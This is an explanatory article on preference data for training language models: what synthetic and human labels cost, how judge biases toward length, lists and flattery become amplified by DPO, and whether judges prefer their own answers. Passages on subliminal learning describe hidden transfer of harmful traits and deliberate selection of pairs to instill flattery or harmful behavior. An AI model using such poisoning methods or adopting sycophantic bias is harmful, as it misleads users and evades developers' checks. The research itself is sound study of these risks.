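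Models write and label all of the synthetic data. An 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 gets a random persona, writes both sides of a short conversation, and produces two versions of the final reply. Qwen3 32B then votes 32 times on which reply is better. For summaries, the Tulu model writes a Reddit-style post and two summaries of it.

The main human-labeled set for general requests is HelpSteer3, in which annotators compared chatbot responses under written guidelines. For summaries, Banerjee and colleagues used Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit comparisons. Banerjee's team trained Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with SFT on the chosen responses and then with DPO, running every combination twice. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b compared the trained models' responses with the human-preferred responses in Anthropic's helpfulness test set and the Reddit test set, on 2,048 prompts per task.

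On general requests, most of the benefit from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. After that, results leveled off for Llama and Qwen, while Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6 percent to 79.4 percent at $1,000. The share of Olmo's responses that broke off in mid-sentence also rose from 5.5 to 17.5 percent, and Banerjee and colleagues recommend that share as an easy-to-check warning sign of overtraining.

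Training on up to $1,000 worth of HelpSteer3 data barely changed the models' performance. With $13,000 worth, or 10,000 pairs, Llama and Qwen beat their best results from synthetic data, but Olmo did not.

Human data never caught up on summaries. Llama reached 72 percent with synthetic data and 59 percent with $13,000 of human data. Small amounts of human data even did harm to Qwen, which could already summarize:

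| Human-labeled summary pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41 percent |
| 230 | $300 | 20 percent |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28 percent |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42 percent |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52 percent |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53 percent |

Mixing the two kinds of data didn't help either. Because synthetic pairs are so cheap, even a small share of the budget buys a lot of them. If a fraction α goes to human data for general requests, where a human pair costs about 130 times as much, then

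human pairs / synthetic pairs ≈ α / (1 − α) × 1/130

Even when 90 percent of the budget goes to human data, the mixture contains 14 synthetic pairs for every human one. Banerjee and colleagues therefore tried spending 95 to 99 percent of a $13,000 budget on human data. For Llama's summaries, every split scored between 52 and 56 percent, lower than either source alone. Across the models and tasks, no mixture's average was clearly higher than that of the better single source. One possible reason is that models learn different habits from the two sources. Models trained on mixed data wrote summaries averaging 37 tokens, compared with 92 for those trained on synthetic data alone and 213 for those trained on human data alone.

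The kind of human data mattered a lot. Training on SHP, which treats Reddit votes as preferences, made all three models worse. Filtering the data by topic and by the size of the vote difference didn't solve the problem. Reddit users vote for jokes and for comments they happen to see, and the comments don't read like a chatbot's replies.

### How far the budget result reaches

On general requests, human data may catch up with synthetic data well below $13,000, because Banerjee and colleagues tested no human budget between $1,000 and $13,000. Their price of $1.30 per pair also comes from a project in which crowdworkers wrote whole conversations to provoke bad behavior. Dubois and colleagues paid 30 cents for a choice between two finished responses, which would bring the cost of 10,000 pairs down to $3,000. Banerjee and colleagues checked prices only from $1.00 to $1.60. At 30 cents, the gap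 would be much narrower, but human data would still cost several times as much as the few hundred dollars of synthetic data that gave most of the benefit.

The synthetic side could also be cheaper. Writing all the general conversations cost about $16, and judging them cost $1,053 because each pair received 32 votes. With one vote per pair, the total would have been about $48, but the labels would have been noisier. These sums exclude the cost of developing Tulu 3 and Qwen3, which developers who use the models don't have to pay.

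A more serious problem is that the synthetic data resembles the test data. Banerjee and colleagues modeled the general conversations on Anthropic's HH data, using an HH conversation in the generator's prompt as a guide to format and length, and filtered the results to match HH's length distribution. They then tested on HH prompts. They checked that the synthetic data shared no common five-word phrases with the test set, so this isn't contamination in the usual sense. But HelpSteer3's conversations average 1,052 tokens and HH's average 180, so models trained on HelpSteer3 were tested on much shorter conversations than those in their training data.

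The evaluator's instructions may explain part of the gap on summaries. They state that a summary longer than the original post, or one with repeated passages or stray reasoning, should lose to a shorter, cleaner one even if it covers more. Models trained on the human data wrote the longer summaries. Those summaries may well be worse, but a judge with different instructions could give synthetic data a smaller advantage.

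Two of the researchers checked the evaluator by judging 50 comparisons per task themselves:

| Pair of judges | General requests | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 80 percent (κ = 0.58) | 60 percent (κ = 0.21) |
| First researcher and gpt-oss-20b | 72 percent (0.43) | 78 percent (0.56) |
| Second researcher and gpt-oss-20b | 76 percent (0.50) | 66 percent (0.30) |
| gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.8 27B | 84 percent (0.44) | 66 percent (0.30) |

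Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Correcting for chance agreement matters here because the trained models won most comparisons on general requests. Two judges that nearly always pick the trained model will often agree, even if they read nothing. That is why the two LLM judges have higher raw agreement than the two researchers but a lower κ. With 50 items, a result of 75 percent has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the check could detect a terrible evaluator but not a moderately biased one. The annotators also knew what the study was about.

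The experiment compares complete datasets, as Ivison and colleagues did, so it can't isolate the effect of the labels. The SFT stage alone teaches a base model to imitate Tulu 3, which had already learned to chat, and some of the early gain probably comes from this imitation rather than from Qwen3's votes. A stronger generator might also raise the level at which the synthetic data stops helping, and larger models might respond differently from the 7B and 8B models in the study, which were trained with LoRA, a lightweight fine-tuning method. The result is most useful to someone with a small model and a few hundred dollars, for whom synthetic data is clearly the better first purchase.

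### Human labels as examples for AI labelers

For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources. They then worked in two stages to correct the labels without having people read most of the pairs.

In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, people labeled a small "gold" set and language models labeled a larger "silver" set. The researchers repeated this cycle eight times:

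1. They train a reward model on the silver labels and test it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair, they look for similar pairs that nobody has checked yet. They take eight if the reward model got the gold pair wrong. If it was right with probability p, they take 8(1 − p), rounded up. A prediction of 0.6 therefore brings in four new pairs, and a prediction of 0.9 brings in one.
3. Several language models label the new pairs. Their prompt includes similar gold pairs with the human verdicts, so they can see how people decided comparable cases. The researchers combine repeated votes from each model and then combine the models.

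The second stage needs no people. If the best reward model's preference matches a pair's existing label, the pair keeps that label. Otherwise, the language models label it again with the help of gold examples. A separate reward model trained only on human-verified pairs provides another check. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 26 million pairs that remained averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

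Liu and colleagues ran variations of the first cycle to find out what people contributed. Filtering new data with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points over the starting model, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the language models similar human-labeled examples raised the score by 0.9 points over plain AI labeling, which closed part of the gap with human filtering at little extra cost.

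A further test suggests that the annotators' working conditions mattered more than the fact that they were human:

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new data (starting model) | 71.0 | |
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and written criteria for that pair | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a strict checking procedure | 74.2 | +3.2 |

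The three groups of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before annotation, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance. People who only read two responses and picked one, as most crowdworkers do, added almost nothing. Under the full procedure, annotators had to look up factual claims and have a language model run any code. The best human labels in this study therefore relied partly on AI, although a person made every final decision.

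Liu and colleagues also improved their results by flipping the labels on pairs their process had rejected and adding those pairs to the training data. This raised the 8B model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. Yeh and Li found that flipping usually did worse than deleting, but they measured chat models instead of reward models, and their flips relied on automatic methods without human examples. A more reliable check may therefore make flipping safe, though nobody has tested this directly.

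### Sending only some pairs to people

If human labels are accurate but expensive, it makes sense to give people only the pairs where they are likely to change the AI's label. At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, labeling 10,000 pairs costs $13,000 with people and about $100 with AI. Labeling them all with AI and then sending the most doubtful 5 percent to people costs about $750.

The hard part is choosing which 5 percent of pairs to send to people. An obvious method is to pick the pairs on which a judge's repeated votes split most evenly. *CoAnnotating* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used a model's uncertainty in this way to divide annotation work between people and language models. But a judge that makes the same mistake in all 32 votes looks certain, so the pair never reaches a person. Votes may also split evenly because the two responses are equally good, in which case a human label is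 no more informative than the judge's votes.

In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda, Wang and colleagues collected both human and AI labels for about 10,000 pairs, trained reward models on many combinations of these labels, and fit a second model to predict which combination would work best. The chosen combinations produced better reward models than human or AI labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns.

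This is consistent with the budget study, where mixing failed, because Banerjee and colleagues pooled two unrelated datasets in proportion to the money spent on each, while Miranda and colleagues chose between two labels for the same pair. Banerjee and colleagues suggest testing small amounts of targeted human data next. Any system that chooses between labels should also send people some pairs at random, since only these reveal errors that the judge makes with confidence. The same sample can help correct an LLM evaluator's scores statistically.

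### When experts are the standard

Crowdworkers and students can judge everyday requests, but some comparisons need expertise and have no checkable answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested models on one such comparison, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

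Before discussion, when one researcher preferred a proposal, researchers from the other discussion pair agreed only 53 percent of the time, which made the first ratings barely usable as labels. Agreement rose to 68 percent after discussion when counting only ratings that the researcher had marked as strongly confident. With only one of these steps, agreement was lower, at 59 percent for confident ratings before discussion and 49 percent for all ratings after it.

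Recordings of the discussions show why experts disagreed. In 17 percent of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. More careful reading would not resolve the 23 percent in which they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, or another 21 percent in which they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

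For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which both proposals had a strongly confident rating and the ratings differed by at least two points. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs in total. Other researchers' ratings supported the benchmark's choice in 77 percent of these pairs, and this figure serves as the estimate of human performance. Anthropic says the filtering was meant to find cases where people agree, because it is otherwise unclear what a model should be measured against.

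Models from eight developers scored between about 41 and 60 percent. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, got 60 percent at its highest reasoning effort and 48 percent at its lowest. With 92 pairs, guessing will usually give between 40 and 60 percent, so the best result is barely distinguishable from chance and the other models' results are not. Self-preference can't explain the scores, because one model wrote both proposals in every pair.

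Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. They also found that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the research question, despite being instructed not to. Removing the question improved accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals responded to the same question. This remedy won't usually be available for preference datasets, because the labeler normally has to see the prompt.

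The comparison with experts has weaknesses too. Under the schedule in the *TASTE* paper, the researchers spent ten minutes on each proposal, six alone and four in discussion. A reader of the LessWrong post about the paper objected that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web, and another suggested letting several models debate, as the researchers had. More time or better tools might raise both the researchers' and the model's scores. The researchers' score is also uncertain because it rests on only 85 pairs, many proposals appear in more than one pair, and different people often rated the two proposals in a pair.

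Models do much better when an experiment can settle the question. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models and 24 human experts designed experiments for eight AI research problems, and the same coding agent ran them all. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempt's result with less than half the compute, a 2.3-fold advantage (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The two benchmarks test different skills, because designing experiments and reading their results is a different task from judging a written proposal. A model in *TasteVal* can also correct a bad idea after seeing the result, while a labeler in a preference dataset never learns whether its verdict was right.

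## What a trained model picks up from its AI labeler

A labeler's consistent biases, unlike its random mistakes, don't average out over many pairs. Even if the labels favor a trait only slightly, training can make it appear in nearly all of the model's responses.

### From a 60 percent lean to a fixed habit

Suppose every prompt has two equally good answers, one long and one short, and the labeler picks the long one 60 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model explains this with a gap d between the two reward scores:

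sigmoid(d) = 0.6, so e^d = 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and d = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41

With only 100 pairs, chance could put the observed share anywhere from about 50 to 70 percent, so the reward model might learn no lean or an exaggerated one. With 10,000 pairs, the share will almost certainly fall between 59 and 61 percent. If the labeler had no lean and made only random errors, 10,000 pairs would put the gap within about 0.04 of zero.

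A gap of 0.41 looks small, but the chat model trains to maximize the reward. Under the exact solution of the penalized goal, which DPO shares, training multiplies the odds of a long answer by

exp(d / β) = 1.5^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that started out writing long answers half the time would end up writing them 98 percent of the time. Even a weaker lean has a large effect:

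| How often the labeler picks the longer of two equal answers | Share of long answers after training (β = 0.1, starting from 50 percent) |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 52 percent | 69 percent |
| 55 percent | 88 percent |
| 60 percent | 98 percent |

The formula favors these endpoints, but real training usually stops before reaching them. Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect without any training. If a model writes four equally good answers and each has an even chance of being long, a reward model with any bias toward length will pick a long one 15 times out of 16.

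A large enough difference in quality outweighs the labeler's bias toward longer answers. A short answer still gets the higher reward if its better quality adds more than 0.41 to its reward, the advantage that would make the labeler pick it 60 percent of the time if both answers were the same length. The bias therefore decides only close comparisons, but these are common when one model writes both answers.

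A model can also learn to favor length from a labeler that has no preference for it. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, a theoretical paper, identifies two ways this can happen. Either the irrelevant feature predicts the winner directly, as in the example above, or it tends to accompany a feature that does. If accurate answers are usually longer, the model attributes some of the preference for accuracy to length. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) notes that both effects depend only on the distribution the pairs come from, so collecting more pairs from the same distribution doesn't help.

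Adding a few human labels doesn't help much either, as Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. In the example, replacing 5 percent of the labels with human labels that have no lean lowers the overall share only from 60 to 59.5 percent and the reward gap only from 0.41 to 0.38.

### What judges lean toward

The strongest recent measurements come from *Auditing the Judge*, a study by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University. They first looked for features that could explain why people and LLM judges disagreed in some cases. They then took cases where the two had agreed, rewrote answers to add one of these features, and counted how often the judge changed its verdict.

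EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* reports figures from the November 2026 version, which drew on 1,830 disagreements from five public preference datasets. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6 percent of verdicts on average. A focus on implementation reversed 19.6 percent, a professional tone 15.4 percent, technical jargon 8.3 percent and narrative structure 7.9 percent. GPT-4o, which labeled the Tulu 3 data, reversed its verdict in 39.4 percent of the list rewrites. In a separate test, changing the length of an answer reversed 36.6 percent of GPT-4o's verdicts.

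Some reversals may be reasonable, because a rewrite can make an answer easier to use. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) addressed this by asking people about the same rewritten pairs. They had a language model exaggerate one feature of an answer, then rewrite the result to tone that feature down, so both versions had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

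The models picked the more structured version 89.5 percent of the time and the wordier one 60.1 percent. Across all five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases. Flattery, meaning excessive agreement with the user, produced one of the clearest differences. People picked the flattering answer about half the time, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked it roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time.

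### How these leanings reach the trained model

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the training data for the four reward models in their study. When only one answer in a pair had a list or similar structure, it was chosen 65.5 percent of the time. This figure and the 89.5 percent above come from different pairs, so comparing them doesn't show that training strengthened the preference for structure. People also liked the structured rewrites, and the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15 percent of those pairs.

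Jargon is better evidence of magnification. In training pairs where only one answer used jargon, that answer won just 54.4 percent of the time. Yet the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the jargon pairs. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which the exaggerated answer lost, the average gap between the models' leanings and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, so training pairs can change these leanings, at least in reward models.

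An older experiment traced the bias into a chat model. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took pairs from UltraFeedback and removed any that contained the format they were studying. They then added a small number of pairs in which the chosen response had the format and the rejected one was the same text without it. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in the format, so an unbiased model would pick the formatted one about half the time.

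| Share of added pairs | Reward model picks the answer with bold text | Reward model picks the answer with a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 percent | 51.0 percent |
| 0.14 percent | 61.0 percent | 71.5 percent |
| 0.35 percent | 66.0 percent | 74.0 percent |
| 0.70 percent | 88.0 percent | 77.5 percent |

At 0.70 percent, the added pairs number about 500. They have so much influence because the other pairs contain no lists or bold text, so nothing in the data contradicts them. The two responses in each added pair differ only in format, so format is all the reward model can learn from them.

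Zhang and colleagues then used these reward models to label Llama 3 8B's own responses, and trained Llama with DPO on the best and worst of each set of five. Llama already used a lot of bold text and lists, and it used more of both after training, even when the labels came from the reward model trained without the added pairs. That reward model had only a slight bias toward bold text and almost none toward lists. Training can therefore increase the use of a format even after it has been removed from the preference data.

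UltraFeedback favored longer responses less than other data from the same period did. Its chosen responses averaged 198 words and its rejected ones 175, a difference of 13 percent. The difference was 20 percent in a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena and 36 percent in GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval. These sets contain different answers, so the figures don't show that GPT-4 weighed length less than people did when it labeled UltraFeedback. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rating separate aspects reduced the influence of format on GPT-4's ratings. That explanation fits their data poorly, because the 61,135 pairs they measured are the standard version, whose labels come from the overall scores.

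The same study found that Zephyr, which was trained on those pairs, showed little of GPT-4's preference for formatting. GPT-4 Turbo picked the answer with bold text 89.5 percent of the time and the one with a list 76 percent. When the researchers used Zephyr as a reward model, by comparing its probabilities with those of its base model, the figures were 37.5 and 50 percent. Zephyr did favor the answer with exclamation marks 72 percent of the time, although they were slightly less common in UltraFeedback's chosen responses than in its rejected ones. Counting features in a dataset can therefore fail to predict what a model learns from it.

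Newer work makes it clearer that length isn't the only problem. The single-pair datasets that Curci and colleagues tested gave poor results even with a version of the DPO loss that corrects for length. A developer who corrects only for length can end up with a model that exaggerates another feature, like the headings in the experiment by Geng and colleagues.

### Less varied answers

The same arithmetic can reduce the variety of a model's answers. Suppose a model asked for a metaphor about time uses five metaphors equally often, and labelers prefer "time is a river" to each of the others 55 percent of the time. The reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the river against each of the other metaphors by 7.4, and its share rises from 20 to 65 percent. The share of each other metaphor falls from 20 to about 9 percent, even though labelers preferred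 it to the river 45 percent of the time.

Human labels would have the same effect, but AI labels could make it worse. Many developers use the same few judges, so their models might all come to favor the same things.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that different models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. The researchers collected about 26,000 such requests that people had made to chatbots and had more than 70 models answer 100 of them, 50 times each. They turned each answer into a vector and compared the vectors' directions, with a similarity of 1 meaning the same direction. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page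 about success and wealth.

Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human judgments per item and found that reward models and LLM judges matched human ratings less well where people's tastes differed. A single label per pair loses the most information in these cases. They did not test whether preference labels cause the similarity between models. They say the causes are unclear and suggest shared data sources or training on other models' output as possibilities.

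Researchers also disagree about how much similarity there is to explain. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object to the original study's baseline, which compared answers to different requests. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will be similar even if their ideas differ. Of the pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, 20 to 32 percent had a similarity score above 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded that score two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither study has a human baseline, so nobody knows how similar 50 people's answers would be.

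Schaeffer and colleagues also reexamined the best-known example, in which 25 models' metaphors about time appeared to form two groups, rivers and weavers. Among 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5 percent used a river and 13.6 percent a weaver. The answers were still heavily concentrated, but they included many rarer images. A model that can produce those images may only need a different prompt to vary its answers, and prompting did increase variety.

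### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A bias toward lists is visible in the data, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found that traits can also pass from one model to another through text with no visible connection to those traits. They call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature* in April 2026 after a 2025 preprint.

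In the main experiment, the researchers told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a correctly formatted list, then used supervised fine-tuning to train a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal 12 percent of the time before training and more than 60 percent afterwards. Training on numbers from a model that hadn't been told it loved owls had no such effect.

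They then repeated the experiment with a harmful trait. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which is known to make models behave badly on other topics too. They had it write number lists and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the lists gave harmful or hostile answers to neutral questions almost 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for students of well-behaved teachers.

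The effect depends on the two models' origins. GPT-4.1 nano passed traits to copies of itself but not reliably to Qwen 2.5 7B or to other GPT models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights, did pass traits to each other.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain this, and a simplified version is short. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how a small change in weights alters the outputs on the training text. Since the student starts from the teacher's original weights, their outputs differ by about JΔ. One step of training to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

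Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the text is about, so the student moves at least partly toward the teacher's trait. This isn't guaranteed for a student with different starting weights, because it has a different J and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many other reasons.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. In their tests with open models, it depended on the size of the LoRA adapter (the small set of extra weights that LoRA trains) and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually faded when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. With one adapter size, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers under the original system prompt and in 13 percent without a system prompt, close to the 9 percent before training. But the title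 overstates the case, because a better-chosen learning rate and much more data produce the effect with any adapter size and when all the weights are trained.

### When the labeler only scores

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments the teacher writes the training text, so it corresponds to a generator rather than a labeler. A labeler that only picks between a student's own answers has far less room to pass anything on. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*. An unbiased copy of Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five number lists for each prompt, and another copy with an instruction to love a certain animal served as the judge. The judge gave no verdict in words. For each list, the researchers calculated

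score = log p(list | judge told to love cats) − log p(list | neutral judge)

They used the list with the highest score as the chosen response and the one with the lowest as the rejected response. As a check, they also trained a model on the same pairs with the labels swapped. After DPO, they asked each model to pick its favorite from five animals and compared the results with those of a control model:

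| Judge's animal | Change with normal labels | Change with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 |

All six changes go in the expected direction, although those for pandas are tiny. But ordinary labeling projects don't subtract a neutral judge's score, a step that isolates the trait. Magistrali and colleagues also tested a method closer to normal practice, in which the judge read two lists and named the one it preferred. When only the instruction biased the judge, the normally trained model showed a stronger preference for the animal than the swapped one on 0 percent of questions for cats, 12 percent for lions and 34 percent for pandas. If the trait had transferred, these figures should be above 50 percent. When the preference was trained into the judge, they ranged from 0 to 84 percent. This is weak evidence that traits pass through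 written verdicts like those behind most preference datasets.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, left out the subtraction, which would have removed at least 96 percent of the judge's influence in their setup. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns to favor those that score above the group's average. Small Llama and Qwen models wrote invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model with a preference for some animal, and its score was the probability it assigned to the text, which again differs from a written rating.

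Kim and Choi tested 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and animals, and excluded two that failed a validity check. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student shifted measurably toward the animal the judge favored. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7 percent, and sampled answers hardly changed. They report that less benign preferences, such as one for rude answers, did affect the students' answers. They detected no transfer when the student and judge came from different model families.

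They also found how the judge passed on its preference. With invented words, it gave higher scores to those that shared letters with its animal's name. With numbers, it favored larger or smaller ones depending on the animal. The "hidden" trait was therefore a slight bias toward a surface feature, like the bias toward length in the opening example, but one that nobody would think to check for.

### Ordinary pairs that add up to a trait

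If subliminal learning requires a shared base model, labels from another developer's model should be fairly safe. This would cover Zephyr, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4's labels. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) describe an exception in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. They begin with an existing preference dataset and a system prompt s that describes some behavior, such as answering in Spanish. For each response r to a prompt p, they measure how much the system prompt raises its probability under a teacher model:

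Δ(r) = log P(r | s, p) − log P(r | p)

The method selects the pairs with the largest Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected). A model trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish, even though the dataset contained no Spanish. The method also works when the student belongs to a different model family.

Their explanation is that nearly every pair has a slight positive or negative correlation with any given behavior. These correlations mostly cancel out in an ordinary dataset, but selection keeps the positive ones. Suppose each selected pair pushes the model 0.01 units toward the behavior, along with a random push of about 1 unit either way. After 100 pairs, the steady push adds up to 1 unit and the random pushes to about 10, which hides the behavior. After 25,000 pairs, the steady push adds up to 250 units and the random pushes to about 158.

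*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applied the method to traits that matter more for safety. A 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model scored 740,000 pairs from the Tulu 2.5 preference data, and the researchers kept 25,000 to promote either flattery or harmful behavior. DPO on these pairs increased the targeted trait more than DPO on a random selection.

In both studies, the researchers deliberately chose the pairs to produce the trait, so neither shows that an ordinary judge does this by accident. But developers often use a model to decide which pairs to keep. If that model consistently favors pairs with some unwanted correlation, reading individual examples probably won't reveal it.

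### Repeated rounds

Preference training can run in rounds, with each new model writing the responses used to train the next. In self-rewarding training, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024 with Llama 2 70B, the model also scores its own responses, so it needs no outside labeler. Its judging can improve along with its writing, but nothing outside the model corrects its biases, including any preference for its own style.

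A labeler's consistent bias can build up over rounds of training even if each round has only a modest effect. Suppose each round multiplies the odds of a long answer by 1.5 and starts from the model the previous round produced. A model that begins at 50 percent long answers goes to 60, 69, 77, 84 and 88 percent in five rounds. The penalty for departing from the reference model doesn't prevent this if each round uses the latest model as its reference.

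Answer length grows more slowly as nearly all answers become long, because few pairs then differ in length. Quality can also stop improving when a model's answers are about equally good, because the judge's biases and random errors then decide more of the labels.

Magistrali and colleagues measured the buildup of a trait over two rounds, and the result depended on the training method. The figures show the difference in preference for the judge's animal between the models with normal and swapped labels:

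| Judge's animal | SFT, round 1 | SFT, round 2 | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.2 | 1.9 | 13.3 | 8.2 |
| Lion | 2.3 | 3.7 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Panda | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

In the second round, the effect grew for all three animals with SFT on the chosen responses but shrank for all three with DPO, which had started with a much larger effect for cats and lions. The paper's summary emphasizes the growth, but the DPO results show that a second round can also weaken a trait. An outside judge with a fixed preference did the labeling, so the outcome could differ in self-rewarding training, where the judge changes along with the student.

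### Selection by an outside signal

A common reply to worries about such loops is that a model can safely train on its own output if something outside the model selects what to keep. For example, a program can run code against tests or compare a math answer with the known solution. If 60 percent of a model's answers are right, an imperfect check that passes 90 percent of the right answers and 10 percent of the wrong ones raises the share of right answers in the training data to 93 percent.

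This works only if the check doesn't systematically favor some kind of bad answer. Suppose 5 percent of a model's answers have a certain flaw, and the check passes all of them but only 90 percent of the good answers. If the model learns to reproduce whatever passes, the flawed share grows to 13 percent after ten rounds. The model must also produce some good answers to begin with. Many requests for advice or writing have no outside check except people.

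A student model can pick up its teacher's bad behavior even when its training data is filtered for correct answers. Cloud and colleagues had their badly behaved version of GPT-4.1 solve grade-school math problems with written reasoning. They kept only solutions with the right answer and had another model remove any that showed signs of bad behavior, discarding 56 percent in total. A student trained on the rest still gave harmful or hostile answers to about 8 percent of neutral questions, compared with less than 1 percent for students of well-behaved teachers.

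## Measuring whether a judge favors its own model's answers

If a judge favors its own model's answers, that bias can reach a trained model just as a bias toward length or lists can, but it is much harder to measure. Researchers can test for a length bias by making an answer longer without changing its content. They can't change only an answer's author, because another model would write a different answer, which might be better or worse.

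Suppose a judge picks its own answer in 70 percent of comparisons. That rate measures self-preference, the judge's tendency to favor responses it wrote itself, but doesn't show how much of the preference is bias. The judge is biased if its answers are better only half the time, but impartial if they are better 70 percent of the time. Developers usually choose strong models as judges, and a strong model's own answers are often better than the alternatives.

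### Self-recognition as the proposed cause

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that judges favor their own text because they recognize it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarize news articles, and showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, they asked which summary was better and which one the model had written. All three models tended to prefer their own summaries, and GPT-4 identified its own 73.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

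Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, and 500 examples were enough to raise accuracy above 90 percent. The fine-tuned models that recognized their own text better also favored it more. The researchers acknowledged that this correlation doesn't prove recognition causes the preference.

They also labeled the summaries with their sources, then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to favoring the summary mislabeled as their own. The other set showed no clear effect, and neither did Llama 2. So a stated label can sway some judges, but this doesn't show how judges choose when they see only the text.

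None of these tests measured whether the favored summaries were better. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used people's votes from Chatbot Arena as the standard for quality. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the other model's. That difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges they tested.

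But a perfect judge could get a similar result, because voters' mistakes alone can look like self-preference when one model is much stronger than its opponents. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88 percent of these pairs. Suppose its answer was really better in 95 percent of them and voters made a mistake 10 percent of the time. Voters would then pick GPT-4's answer in 86 percent of pairs, nearly always correctly. They would pick the opponent's answer in the other 14 percent, but about two thirds of those votes would be mistakes. A perfect judge would agree with voters 99 percent of the time when they picked GPT-4's answer and 32 percent of the time when they picked the opponent's, which gives a "bias" of 0.67.

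### Tasks with a right answer

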